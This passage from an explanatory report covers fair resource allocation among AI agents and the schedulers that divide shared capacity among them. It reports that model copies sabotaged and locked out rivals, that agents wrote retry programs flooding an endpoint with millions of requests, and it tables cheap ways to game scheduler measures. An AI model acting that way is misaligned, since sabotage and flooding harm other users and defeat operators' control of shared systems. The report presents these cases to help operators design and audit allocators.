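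pf + (1 − p)(1 − f)

where p is the agent's disposition. An agent with p = 1 follows the forecast, and one with p = 0 does the opposite.

The starting dispositions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the agents' forecasts are similar, their chances of trying therefore average one half, whatever the forecast. Seven agents then produce an average demand of 3.5 at every capacity, and Johnson does report an average of three to four for the population with groups. Fair coins have the same average, and their overload follows from the binomial formula:

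| Capacity | Overload, coins weighted C/7 | Overload, fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The columns cross between capacities 3 and 4, where the ratio of capacity to agents is about one half. Johnson finds his crossover at the same ratio. At capacity 1, he reports 91.5% overload for the population with groups, close to the 94% for fair coins. So most of the headline pattern appears without any language model, as a difference between agents that know the ratio and agents that try about half the time regardless of it.

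Low overload at high capacity isn't clearly a success either. When capacity is six and demand averages 3.5, more than a third of the capacity goes unused. The weighted coins overload more often because they are weighted to fill it.

Johnson also reports that some agents "profit handsomely" when capacity is scarcest, with agents that followed the forecast winning 84% of rounds. But an agent also wins by holding back during an overload. At capacity 1, demand stays within capacity in only 8.5% of rounds, so at least nine in ten of those wins came from holding back, which would leave a hospital monitor's data unsent.

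Two findings hold up better. Identical agents that adapt had the most overload, because they learned the same thing and moved together in herds of up to seven. Splitting agents into opposing groups limited the size of those herds and reduced overload under scarcity. However, external code sorted the agents into these groups by disposition, and Johnson leaves open whether real devices would do anything similar.

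The models are also very weak by current standards. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and all the models have between 124 and 410 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Johnson argues that models of this size suit small devices without a reliable connection. Their weakness makes the study a poor guide to agents like B, which plans its work and can write code to send its own requests.

### The follow-up with larger models

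To show that small models aren't the cause, Johnson cites *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), from a few weeks earlier. In its most-quoted comparison, four agents share a resource with room for two. Large models (GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and small ones (GPT-3.5-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) in 53.8%. Four agents that each decided by flipping a fair coin would overload it in 31.25% of rounds.

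Johnson describes this as the same game, but Mori and Johnson told their agents both the capacity and the number of players. With two places for four agents, the ratio of capacity to agents is one half, where Johnson's curves cross and sophistication should make little difference. If large models do worse at that point, something besides the ratio must affect the results.

The coin is also a questionable benchmark, because Mori and Johnson told the agents to maximise their own score, and fair coins don't do that. In this game, an agent does equally well by trying or holding back when each of the others tries with a probability of about 0.65. If all four try at that rate, overload occurs in 57% of rounds. The small models were therefore close to what self-interested players would do, while the large ones tried more often than was in their own interest.

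It isn't clear that model size caused the difference. The 43 runs varied the number of agents, the capacity, the model, the source of randomness and a personality prompt all at once, and Mori and Johnson report no significance test for the comparison. In groups of three large-model agents sharing capacity for one, overload was 25% when the prompt described every agent as cautious and 89% when it described every agent as optimistic. A few more optimists among the large-model groups could therefore account for the 19-point gap.

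The 72.5% and another figure in the paper can't both describe the same runs. With four agents and two places, at least three agents must try in every overloaded round, so the average large-model agent must have tried during an overload in at least 54% of all rounds. But Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 large-model agents from their four-agent runs in a cluster whose average is 21%.

The optimists overloaded the resource mainly because each of them tried to use it in nearly nine rounds out of ten. A lower request rate would fix that, but staggering their requests wouldn't. Mori and Johnson suggest that similar models reason alike and so act at the same moment, but in the groups that shared a personality, the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated. Stronger correlation would have made total demand more variable. If N agents have a correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of their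 total demand is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, so for four agents a correlation of 0.2 raises the variance by 60%.

### Hundreds of agents with written strategies

Asking a model for a decision every round gets expensive as groups grow. Willis and colleagues instead asked each model to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. Half of the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for a collective one, using four synonyms for each attitude. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini produced 9,216 programs, which played in groups of 4 to 256 for 20 rounds.

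One of the three games is the shared stock described earlier. In the public goods game, each player keeps 1 unit or contributes it to a pot that is doubled and split equally among all players. In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 units if at least half of the players contribute, and a player who doesn't contribute keeps 1 unit more than one who does. Players see only how many others cooperated in the last round. Willis and colleagues score the total payoff from 0% (the worst possible) to 100% (the best).

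No model was best throughout. In the public goods game, Gemini's selfish strategies still cooperated enough to produce a good total, while groups of GPT's selfish strategies came close to the worst possible result. In the stock game, Gemini did well in groups of four with any mix of instructions, so someone testing only four agents could have chosen it for a large deployment. But in groups of 64, it reached only about 50% even when every strategy came from a collective prompt, whereas Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well in groups of every size.

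Agents can also cooperate too much. In the collective risk game, only half of the players need to contribute, and contributions beyond that are wasted. Groups in which every model had collective instructions often contributed too much, and the models did best when about half of the group had those instructions.

Willis and colleagues then simulated selection in a population of 512 users, each with a model and an instruction. After four games, every user compares its payoff with that of a random other user and may copy the other's choice. The chance of copying is 50% if the payoffs are equal and rises to 73% if the other user's payoff is higher by the largest possible amount, so a higher payoff only mildly increases the chance of being copied. The table shows the population after 2,000 such generations, averaged over 100 simulations.

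| Game | Total payoff, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Total payoff, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Shared stock | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

Selfish instructions took over in large groups in all three games. One reason is that each player gains less from its own restraint as the group grows. A unit contributed to the public pot returns half a unit to the contributor in a group of four, but only a thirty-second of a unit in a group of 64. Another is that small groups are more likely to be all collective by chance. If half of all users are collective, about one in sixteen groups of four will consist entirely of them, and the high payoffs in those groups attract imitators, whereas a group of 64 will practically never be all collective.

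An operator's cooperative default instructions may therefore not last if users can change them. Suppose the owners of A to D can each edit their agent's prompt and compare results. An owner who switches to "finish my jobs first" gets faster service, and others will copy the change. The simulation leaves out switching costs and brand loyalty, and its exact results depend on how strongly users respond to payoffs. Willis and colleagues therefore present it as showing the direction of selection, not as predicting how fast any real population would change.

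Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite kept the stock in good shape in groups of four here, but four copies of it emptied the energy reserve in nine out of ten runs when need was furthest above peak renewal. The games differ in several ways. One is that restraint keeps the stock completely full in the stock game, which makes it easier to sustain. Another is that the model wrote its strategy for the whole stock game in advance, while in the energy study it chose afresh each round. If planning ahead made the difference, asking agents for a plan before they start could help with short-sightedness. Nobody has tested this with the energy reserve.

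### Do more capable models do better or worse?

Johnson's title suggests that more capable models do worse, but his experiment doesn't compare models by capability. His more sophisticated populations use the same small models and add variety, adaptation and grouping. The energy study and the study of written strategies each compare three models from different makers, but neither compares a strong model with a weak one from the same maker. The closest any of the three studies comes to testing capability is the extra reasoning effort in the energy study, which helped one model out of three.

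Willis and colleagues reported in the abstract of their paper's first version, from February 2026, that newer models tended to produce worse outcomes than older ones when agents put their own gain first. The May version tests only current models and no longer makes that claim. The main direct evidence that larger models overuse shared resources more is therefore Mori and Johnson's comparison, which has uncontrolled differences.

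Studies of other kinds of cooperation have mixed results. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, told agents to maximise the group's revenue in a setting where they lost nothing by helping one another. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. But the experiment tested whether agents help one another, and a model that shares information poorly may still be good at limiting its own resource use.

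Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a conflict among three copies of a model that had to convert the same program, each into a different language, and did not know at first that the others existed. Every model tested sabotaged its rivals. With the recent Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The Mythos copies still often locked the others out before making peace, and Anthropic concludes that models more capable in execution are "not necessarily more coordinated".

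This evidence doesn't support a general rule that capability helps or hurts. An operator who plans to upgrade the model behind A to D would do better to test the old and new models on the same endpoint, with the same prompts and at several levels of capacity. The comparison should measure useful output as well as overload, because otherwise a model that requests too little capacity will look better.

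### Agents that can write their own requests

In all three studies, each agent picks one move per round from a short list. The agents can't resend a request, start copies of themselves or negotiate, and they don't do real work. The studies also don't test whether a price, a penalty or a cap would change the agents' behaviour, or whether agents would distort a measure that sets their share.

In a more realistic test, Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote background programs that requested service 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, or about 20,000 requests per job. Anthropic doesn't give the number of agents or the system's capacity, so it is unclear how many jobs these requests displaced. But the pattern resembles the congestion collapse that Nagle described,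 except that the agents wrote the retry programs themselves.

Such floods could be worse when the agents are similar. In another Anthropic experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a shared program at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch, a separate line of work on the code, the same name. Agents this alike may also choose the same retry interval and start at the same moment. A load test for the endpoint should therefore start all the agents together and let them write their own retry code.

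## Deciding what division to aim for

A cap on total load prevents congestion but doesn't settle who gets how much. Suppose agent A can use 100 tokens a second, B 250, C 500 and D 900. Together they can use 1,750, but the endpoint can serve only 1,200. The allocator admits no more than that, so congestion doesn't reduce the value of the tokens served. A token is worth 1 unit to A, B or C and 3 units to D, whose literature search is urgent today.

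The highest total value comes from serving D first. D gets all 900 tokens, the others share the remaining 300, and the total is 3,000 units a second. Maximizing the total is the natural goal for a company that owns all four agents and cares only about their combined output. But the operator has to know and compare what a token is worth to each agent. If it learns this by asking, every agent has a reason to exaggerate. The goal also puts no limit on how badly one agent can do, since the total stays the same if A, which has customers waiting, gets nothing.

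Pareto efficiency is a much weaker requirement. A division is Pareto efficient if no other division makes one agent better off without making another worse off. Checking this doesn't require comparisons between agents, but the requirement rules out little more than waste. Giving D 900 tokens and C 300 is Pareto efficient, and so is serving A, B and C in full and leaving 350 for D. A fixed split of 300 each is not, because it leaves capacity idle while C and D wait.

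The fixed split protects each agent from the others, and a designer can keep that protection without the waste by guaranteeing that no agent does worse than it would with a fixed equal part. This guarantee is usually called the sharing incentive, because an owner who would do better with its own quarter of the hardware has no reason to join a pool. Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, consider it appropriate when every agent contributes equally to the system. Here the guarantee conflicts with maximizing total value. With fixed parts, A, B and C could together use 650 tokens a second, but they get only 300 when D comes first.

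### Max-min fairness at one endpoint

Max-min fairness makes the smallest share as large as possible, then the next smallest, and gives nobody more than it asks for. At the endpoint, the allocator can find this division in three steps:

1. An equal split of 1,200 tokens among four agents is 300 each. A wants only 100, so it gets 100.
2. That leaves 1,100 for three agents, or 367 each. B wants only 250, so it gets 250.
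3. That leaves 850 for two agents, or 425 each. C and D both want more, so each gets 425.

Every agent ends up with its demand or 425, whichever is smaller. The division is Pareto efficient, and it meets the equal-part guarantee.

It is also strategyproof. D gets 425 whether it declares 900 or 9,000, whereas under proportional division the larger declaration would increase its share. B could raise its share to 367 by declaring 500, but it has no use for the extra 117 tokens. Declaring less than it needs can reduce an agent's share but never increase it.

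Max-min fairness divides tokens without regard to their value, so it yields 2,050 units in the example instead of 3,000. Weighted max-min fairness is a compromise that raises each agent's share in proportion to its weight until the agent has what it asked for or the capacity runs out. If D has a weight of 3 and the others have 1, A still gets its 100, and B, C and D divide the other 1,100 in the ratio 1:1:3.

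| Division | A | B | C | D | Total value | Equal-part guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal parts (tokens used) | 100 | 250 | 300 | 300 | 1,550 | Met |
| Max-min fairness | 100 | 250 | 425 | 425 | 2,050 | Met |
| Weighted max-min, D counts three times | 100 | 220 | 220 | 660 | 2,520 | Broken for B and C |
| Highest total value (one of several) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 900 | 3,000 | Broken for B and C |

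With weights, each agent is guaranteed a weighted share instead of an equal one. C's guarantee drops from a quarter of the endpoint to a sixth, or 200 tokens. Agents can't change the weights by misreporting, because the operator sets them, although the agents' owners can still argue about them. Google uses such weights in its internal market for AI chips, where company-level administrators weight business units by their impact (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026, *Quota Marketplace*).

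### Proportional fairness

A division is proportionally fair if no change to it would make the agents' percentage gains and losses add up to more than zero. This is equivalent to maximising the sum of the logarithms of the agents' rates. With a single endpoint, the proportionally fair division is the same as the max-min division, because an extra token is a larger percentage gain for an agent that has fewer. The operator doesn't have to compare the value of different agents' tokens, because tripling the value of D's tokens, for example, changes no percentage.

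The two goals differ once agents need several resources. Suppose a second endpoint provides another 1,200 tokens a second. Each unit of D's work now takes one token from each endpoint, while A uses only the first and B only the second. C is idle, and the other three have unlimited work of equal value.

| Goal | D | A | B | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min fairness | 600 | 600 | 600 | 1,800 |
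| Proportional fairness | 400 | 800 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Highest total value | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 2,400 |

Between the first row and the second, D loses a third of its rate while A and B each gain a third, so the percentage changes add up to a net gain. Between the second row and the third, D would lose 100% and A and B would gain 50% each, so the changes add up to zero. Proportional fairness therefore accounts for D's work using twice as much capacity, but still gives D an equal share, a third of each endpoint.

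Proportional fairness is not strategyproof, because misreporting a job's needs can increase its share. *Multi-resource fairness* (Bonald and Roberts, 2014) gives an example with two jobs and two resources. Job 1 needs half a unit of the first resource for every unit of the second, and job 2 needs the reverse. Each job gets two thirds of the resource it needs most. Reporting job 1's need for the first resource as two thirds of a unit instead of a half raises its share to three quarters and reduces job 2's to a half.

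### Fair queueing

On a network link, the allocator can produce the max-min division without asking senders how much bandwidth they want. Nagle's separate queues nearly achieve this. Demers, Keshav and Shenker (1989) pointed out in *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm* that taking one packet from each queue in turn ignores packet length, so a sender of long packets gets more bandwidth. A model endpoint that took one request from each agent in turn would have the same flaw. An agent with 4,000-token requests would get eight times as many tokens as one with 500-token requests.

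Their correction starts from an imaginary link that sends one bit from each waiting queue in turn. A real link has to send whole packets, so the algorithm works out when each packet would finish on the imaginary link and sends the packets in that order. It measures time in rounds, where one round sends one bit from every active queue. If a packet of P bits arrives in round R, and the sender's previous packet finishes in round F′, the new packet finishes in round

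F = max(F′, R) + P

Suppose A has a queue of 400-bit packets and C has a queue of 1,000-bit packets, both starting at round 0. A's packets finish in rounds 400, 800, 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000, and C's in rounds 1,000 and 2,000. The link therefore sends two packets from A, then one from C, then two more from A, and after 2,000 rounds A and C have each sent 2,000 bits. At any moment, the amount a sender has sent is within one maximum-sized packet of the amount the imaginary link would have sent for it.

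If the endpoint's four agents shared a link this way, A and B would stay below the common limit and their queues would keep emptying. C and D would split the rest, getting 425 units a second each. D's other 475 would pile up in its own queue, or the link would drop them.

If the link instead serves packets in order of arrival, each agent gets a share roughly proportional to what it sends. D would get 617 and A 69. If D sent ten times as much, it would get 1,096 and A would get 12. Under fair queueing, D gains nothing by flooding and may even get less. Demers and colleagues simulated a sender that transmitted at twice the link's speed alongside a file transfer and an interactive session. When packets were served in order of arrival, the flood shut out the other two almost completely. Under fair queueing, the other two got their fair shares, and the flooder got much less than its fair share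 because the algorithm also counted the packets that the link had dropped against it.

Light users also wait less, since a short message from A no longer queues behind D's backlog. But fair queueing doesn't make up for badly written senders. In a simulation of an overloaded link, senders that couldn't reduce their load kept losing and resending packets, and useful throughput was 12% below the optimum. Fair queueing at the endpoint would therefore protect A from an agent with a bad retry program, but that agent could still waste its own share on duplicates.

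The allocator also has to decide who counts as a user. If it gives each program its own queue, D can split into four workers that each want 225 tokens a second. A still gets 100, but B, C and each of the four workers get 183, so D's total rises from 425 to 733. Demers and colleagues saw this problem with processes on one computer and instead counted each pair of source and destination as a user. They acknowledged that a malicious sender could get around this by sending to many destinations. For the endpoint, one queue per owner is safer, as long as owners can't easily open new accounts.

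### Several resources at once

Jobs on a shared cluster need processors (CPUs) and memory in different proportions. One simple rule is to add up each user's percentage shares of all resources and equalise the sums. In slides on their work, Ghodsi and colleagues show how this can break the equal-part guarantee. In their example, a cluster has 70 CPUs and 70 GB of memory. One user's tasks need 2 CPUs and 2 GB each, and another's need 1 CPU and 2 GB each. Equal sums give the first user 15 tasks, which take 43% of each resource, but that user could run 17.5 tasks with half the cluster.

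Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011), in *Dominant Resource Fairness*, proposed a rule without this problem. A user's dominant resource is the one its tasks need the largest fraction of, and its dominant share is the fraction of that resource the user receives. Dominant resource fairness (DRF) applies max-min fairness to these dominant shares. DRF is widely used in distributed systems, according to *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (2025).

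Their example has 9 CPUs and 18 GB. User 1 needs 1 CPU and 4 GB per task, which is 1/9 of the CPUs and 2/9 of the memory, so memory is its dominant resource. User 2 needs 3 CPUs and 1 GB, or 1/3 of the CPUs and 1/18 of the memory, so its dominant resource is CPUs. If user 1 runs y tasks and user 2 runs z, DRF looks for the largest y and z that satisfy

y + 3z ≤ 9 (CPUs)
4y + z ≤ 18 (memory)
2y/9 = z/3 (equal dominant shares)

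The answer is y = 3 and z = 2. User 1 gets 3 CPUs and 12 GB, user 2 gets 6 CPUs and 2 GB, and each has two thirds of its dominant resource. Four gigabytes stay idle, but neither user can use them because no CPUs are left.

A scheduler can avoid solving these equations by starting a task for the user with the smallest dominant share whenever there is room. If it begins with user 2, that user's share rises to 1/3. User 1 then gets two tasks, which bring its share to 4/9, user 2 gets its second, and user 1 gets its third.

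DRF meets the equal-part guarantee, since half the cluster would allow user 1 only 2.25 tasks and user 2 only 1.5. It is also Pareto efficient and envy-free. Envy-free means no user would rather have another's bundle. User 1, for example, could run only half a task with user 2's bundle.

### Why misreporting does not pay under DRF

Parkes and colleagues give a short proof for the case in which every user needs some of every resource. Let x be the common dominant share when all users tell the truth, and x′ the common dominant share after one of them lies.

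If x′ is no larger than x, the liar gets at most a fraction x′ of any resource. It then has no more of its dominant resource than before, so it can't run more tasks. For example, if user 2 claims to need 4 GB per task instead of 1, the common share falls to 0.6 and user 2 runs 1.8 tasks instead of 2.

If x′ is larger than x, all the other users get more of every resource, including one that had run out when everyone told the truth. This leaves less of it for the liar, who needs it for every task and so runs fewer tasks. For example, if user 1 claims to need only half a CPU per task, the common share rises to 0.8, but user 2 then takes 7.2 of the 9 CPUs. User 1 is left with 1.8, enough for 1.8 tasks instead of 3.

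Parkes and colleagues use a more elaborate proof to extend the result to weighted users and to users who don't need every resource. They also show that when a group of users lies together, at least one member gains nothing.

The proof assumes that tasks need resources in fixed proportions. A model server may not fit this assumption, because it can either keep intermediate results in memory or recompute them, trading memory for processor time. The proof also assumes that a user can run a fraction of a task. When a task fails unless it gets its whole bundle of resources, no mechanism can be strategyproof and Pareto efficient while meeting the equal-part guarantee.

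Even when the assumptions hold, DRF can produce results that users find odd. Suppose one user needs the first resource and a trace of the second, and two other users need the second and a trace of the first. DRF gives each user about half of its dominant resource, so nearly half of the first resource stays idle. If the first user needed none of the second resource, it would get all of the first.

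Adding capacity can also leave a user worse off. If the cluster in the example doubles its memory to 36 GB, user 1's tasks no longer need a larger share of the memory than of the CPUs, and DRF splits the CPUs equally. User 1 then runs 4.5 tasks, but user 2 drops from 2 tasks to 1.5. Ghodsi and colleagues note that any rule that is Pareto efficient and meets the equal-part guarantee can cause such losses.

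### What fairness costs in total value

In the original example, proportional fairness gives user 1 about 91% of the memory and user 2 about 55% of the CPUs, and leaves nothing idle. The dominant shares total 1.45, compared with 1.33 under DRF. Ghodsi and colleagues reach the same division through a market in which users start with equal parts and trade. They rejected the market because user 2 can raise its share to 60% by claiming to need 2 GB per task instead of 1.

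Bonald and Roberts think this worry is exaggerated. A liar has to know how many other jobs there are and what they need, and on a busy system this changes all the time. In their example, the false claim that raised job 1's share from two thirds to three quarters would instead lower it from two thirds to a half if there were two jobs like job 2. In their simulations, where jobs arrived at random, all the rules gave similar speeds when load was balanced. When one resource was much busier than the other, proportional fairness made one class of jobs considerably faster and barely slowed the rest.

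Their claim that the rules are equally strategyproof in practice rests on weak evidence, namely that they found no lie that benefits the agent telling it. An agent that runs for months can try false claims and keep using the ones that work. But for short jobs from many different owners, the argument is convincing, and proportional fairness may well be the better choice.

DRF can do much worse than 1.33 against 1.45. Parkes and colleagues describe a cluster with m resources, where each resource has one specialist who needs only that resource, and a crowd of other users need all resources equally. The sum of dominant shares is highest, at m, if each specialist gets all of its resource. DRF instead gives every user the same dominant share. With two resources, two specialists and 98 others, that share is 1/99, and the sum is about 1.01 instead of 2. As the crowd grows, the loss approaches a factor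 of m.

Like DRF, any mechanism that is strategyproof, is envy-free or meets the equal-part guarantee can lose almost a factor of m in the worst case. An operator who insists on even one of these properties therefore can't also have a good guarantee on total value. However, the sum of dominant shares isn't quite what an operator cares about, because it treats a tenth of the memory as worth the same to every user.

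Bei, Li and Luo (2022), in *Fair and Efficient Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing*, argued for comparing mechanisms with the best *fair* division instead, and found some that do better than DRF by that measure. The possible improvement depends on the number of resources. Lou and Luo (2026), in *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing*, present a mechanism for two resources that keeps all four of DRF's properties. With n users, the best fair division beats it by at most a factor of 1 + 1/n, which is 25% for four users and 1% for a hundred. They also prove that with three or more resources, every strategyproof mechanism with the equal-part guarantee can still lose the full factor of m. An operator who rations only processors and memory may therefore gain by replacing DRF, but one who also rations bandwidth can't get a better worst-case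 guarantee from such a mechanism.

### When demand changes over time

All these goals describe a division at one moment, but a division that is fair and efficient at every moment can still be unfair and inefficient over a day. Suppose C and D each have a job that the endpoint could finish in one minute if it ran alone. If they share the endpoint equally, both finish after two minutes. If C goes first, C finishes after one minute and D still finishes after two. *Fair and Efficient Allocations with Limited Demands* (Narayana and Kash, 2021) finds that DRF is inefficient in many natural cases of this kind, where users have a finite amount of work. Equal shares at each moment can also leave agents with very unequal total delays, so *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) judges fairness by each agent's slowdown over its whole task.

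A similar loss occurs when the value of an agent's tokens changes over time. Suppose the endpoint can serve 1,200 tokens in each of two periods, only C and D are active, and either could use all the tokens. C's tokens are worth 3 units each in the first period and 1 in the second, and D's are worth 1 and then 3. Max-min fairness gives each agent 600 tokens per period, so each collects 600 × 3 + 600 × 1 = 2,400 units. If C took the whole first period and D the whole second, each would collect 3,600. This is each agent's ideal utility, the amount it would get if its most valuable requests, up to an equal share of capacity, were all served. Sivan and colleagues note that, in general, max-min fairness is efficient only if demand stays constant over time.

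Now suppose C has no work in the first period. Max-min fairness in each period gives D 1,200 tokens and then 600, and gives C only 600 in total. The allocator could even out the totals by reserving the second period for C, so that each agent gets 1,200 tokens. But D then collects only 1,200 units, half of what a fixed equal share would have given it. If D had sent nothing in the first period, the allocator would have split the second period equally and D would have collected 1,800 units, so D does better under this rule by leaving the endpoint idle in the first period.

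## Choosing measures that agents cannot cheaply distort

Max-min fairness and DRF give agents no reason to lie about what they need, but most allocators read more than stated needs. They may also consider how long a job has waited, which account sent it, or how busy a user's machines were last week. An agent can change many of these without misreporting anything. An operator can look for the weak ones before launch with an audit:

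1. List every quantity the allocator reads, including timestamps, account names and anything it calculates from past use.
2. Write down who can change each one. This may be the agent, its owner, other agents, or an outsider whose text the agent reads.
3. Find the cheapest way to change it without doing more useful work.
4. Estimate what the change costs the agent, what the agent gains and what the others lose.
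5. Work out how the change would show in the logs, and whether honest work could leave the same trace.

An operator can use a measure to set shares if an agent would lose more than it gained by distorting it, or if the operator could reliably detect the distortion in the logs. If neither is true, the operator can still record the measure but shouldn't reward agents for it. The audit covers only the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, so a measure that passes can still be noisy.

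### Requested amount

Division in proportion to stated demand fails this audit. With the demands from the last section (100, 250, 500 and 900 tokens a second for A, B, C and D), D gets 617 tokens a second if all four agents tell the truth and 815 if it alone doubles its stated demand to 1,800. D loses nothing by overstating, while the other three lose 198 between them, with A dropping from 69 to 45. By stating 2,550, D would get the full 900 it can use.

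Comparing what D received with what it used does not reveal the exaggeration, because D uses all 815. The exaggeration shows only when D can have as much as it likes, so an operator can lift the limits for a few minutes at random moments and record what each agent takes. An agent that recognises the test can still send filler requests while it lasts, so this works best where an agent must give something up to use tokens.

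### Utilisation and occupancy

Users can inflate measured use, just as they can overstate their needs when asked. In a talk on DRF, Ghodsi and colleagues described a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for example 80% of the time. Some users added loops to their programs that did nothing except occupy the processor. This took little effort and kept everyone else from using the machines. An empty loop looks just like a real calculation in a processor log, so the operator would have had to check what the programs produced.

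In their other real case, a cloud provider set separate quotas for "map" slots, where programs process pieces of data independently, and "reduce" slots, where they combine the results. Users who found that the map quota was low rewrote their map work to run in reduce slots. This needn't waste processor time, but the provider can no longer tell from its records which kind of slot its users need.

Ghodsi and colleagues also give a hypothetical example of a scheduler that tries to keep a cluster as full as possible. The cluster has 100 CPUs and 100 GB of memory, and each of two users has tasks that need 1 CPU and 2 GB. Memory runs out after 50 tasks, leaving half the CPUs idle. If user 1 claims to need 2 CPUs per task, 50 of its tasks appear to fill the cluster completely, so the scheduler favours user 1. Reported utilisation rises to 100%, but half the CPUs are still idle.

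Research computing has a similar problem even when nobody games the measures. For FAIR-Compute, a British project on sharing research computers, Zachariadis and colleagues interviewed seven organisations between February and June 2026, including a university cluster, national computing services and a government department. Every operator distinguished occupancy (the resources a job holds) from utilisation (the resources doing useful computation). Interactive sessions widen the gap because they have to keep running to preserve their state, even when nobody is using them. One director said that the science obtained from an allocation was "poorly correlated with the allocation units being used".

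Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, analysed 40 million job records from Alibaba's GPU clusters. In 52.7% of the records, the job had a place on a machine with enough GPUs but never became ready to run. Because this figure counts records rather than hours, it doesn't show what share of GPU time was lost. It also excludes jobs that became ready but stopped soon afterwards.

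Zhang and Liao trained a model to predict which jobs would become ready, then replayed the trace, giving priority to the jobs it rated most likely to do so. The share of GPUs held by jobs that never became ready fell from 43.6% to 27.2%. This improvement may not hold in practice, because seven of the model's nine inputs come from the request itself, including the job's type and declared duration. Once users learn which descriptions get jobs admitted first, some will change their own to match.

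Zachariadis and colleagues recommend dividing utilisation by occupancy and reporting the result alongside at least one indicator of what the work achieved. The ratio is good for finding reserved machines that sit idle, but it would be a bad basis for setting shares because, as the search company's users showed, an empty loop can easily raise it.

### Requested run time

Many schedulers use users' estimates of how long each job will run to fit short jobs into gaps between long ones. They usually kill a job that exceeds its estimate, so users request more time than they expect to need. Zachariadis and colleagues surveyed ten people, mostly staff who run or support research computers, and respondents described systematic overestimation. Ten responses can't show how common this is among users themselves, but the interviews are consistent with them.

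Their model treats padding as insurance. A user knows roughly how long a job might take, but not exactly, and chooses the requested time that maximises the average of

V − κW − h

Here V is the value of the finished job, W the wait before it starts, κ the value lost per hour of waiting and h any penalty for a wrong estimate. Jobs that request more time usually wait longer, because a large gap in the schedule is harder to find.

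Suppose D has a job worth 10 units that takes 1 hour with 80% probability and 3 hours otherwise. Each hour of waiting subtracts 0.5 units, and the wait is as long as the requested time. A killed job scores zero.

| Rule | D's average if it asks for 1 hour | D's average if it asks for 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Kill at the limit | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| Kill at the limit, and charge 0.6 per unused hour | 7.6 | 7.54 |
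| Pause at the limit, and resume after 2 more hours of waiting | 9.3 | 8.5 |

Under the plain killing rule, D asks for 3 hours although it usually needs one. A charge of 0.6 units per unused hour is just enough to stop D from padding its request, but one job in five is then killed after using an hour of capacity. Pausing works better here. Under that rule, D does best by asking for 1 hour as long as the second wait is shorter than 10 hours.

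Pausing can still reward an agent for requesting too little time. If the second wait is shorter than 2 hours, an agent with a job that certainly needs 3 hours gains by requesting only 1 hour. Zachariadis and colleagues therefore charge for time beyond the request in their version of the rule. The program must also be able to save its state, or pausing it destroys the work.

The log of a single job can't distinguish insurance from abuse, since four out of five of D's 3-hour requests end after an hour even when D is being reasonable. A long record is better evidence. If none of an agent's last hundred jobs used even half of the requested time, uncertainty is probably not the only reason for its large requests. The same applies to token limits, since an agent that can't predict how many attempts a task will take has a reason to ask for the largest limit available.

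### When a scheduler combines several measures

Slurm, a scheduler common on research computers, ranks waiting jobs by a weighted sum. In simplified form,

priority = w₁ × waiting time + w₂ × fairshare + w₃ × service class + w₄ × job size + w₅ × partition

Fairshare falls as an account uses more, and older use counts for less. A partition is a group of machines with its own queue. Administrators choose the weights, but users can influence every term:

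| Term | Cheapest way to change it | Cost to the user | Possible trace in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | Submit placeholder jobs early | Almost none | Jobs that change or disappear just before they start |
| Fairshare | Use a second account | The effort of getting one | Several accounts running the same programs |
| Service class | Call routine work urgent | None, unless urgent work costs more | Urgent results that nobody collects for hours |
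| Job size | Split or merge jobs | Repeated set-up | Groups of near-identical jobs |
| Partition | Choose a queue meant for other work | Sometimes a slower run | Special hardware that sits idle during the job |

Zachariadis and colleagues ran four simulation experiments to test how much such rules matter. They couldn't get job logs from any British operator on workable terms, so they used a year of public records from Anvil, a cluster at Purdue University. Anvil was only about a quarter busy, and the average wait was between 2 and 6 minutes under every rule they tried. To create competition, they generated similarly structured synthetic jobs and packed them more densely. The results for busy systems come from single samples of these jobs, so small differences mean little.

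In the first experiment, a search program looked for weights that did well on several goals at once. Four representative settings all had a utilisation of about 87%, but their average slowdown ranged from 8.2 to 13.3. The setting with the highest utilisation also had the highest slowdown, but it had the smallest gap between the best-served and worst-served accounts. An operator who looked only at utilisation could end up with 60% more slowdown while raising utilisation by one percentage point.

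They also ran four searches with a single goal each. Each search tried a limited number of settings, so the best result it found may not be the best possible, and the resulting table is noisy. The search for low slowdown found a higher utilisation (91.9%) than the search for high utilisation did (91.4%). The search for a small gap between accounts found a lower waiting time and a lower slowdown than the searches for those goals did. The utilisation search produced waits about 10% longer than the others, but this may just be a poor search result, since it also failed to find the highest utilisation.

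The second experiment compared practical rules with a schedule that a solver computed from full information about every job:

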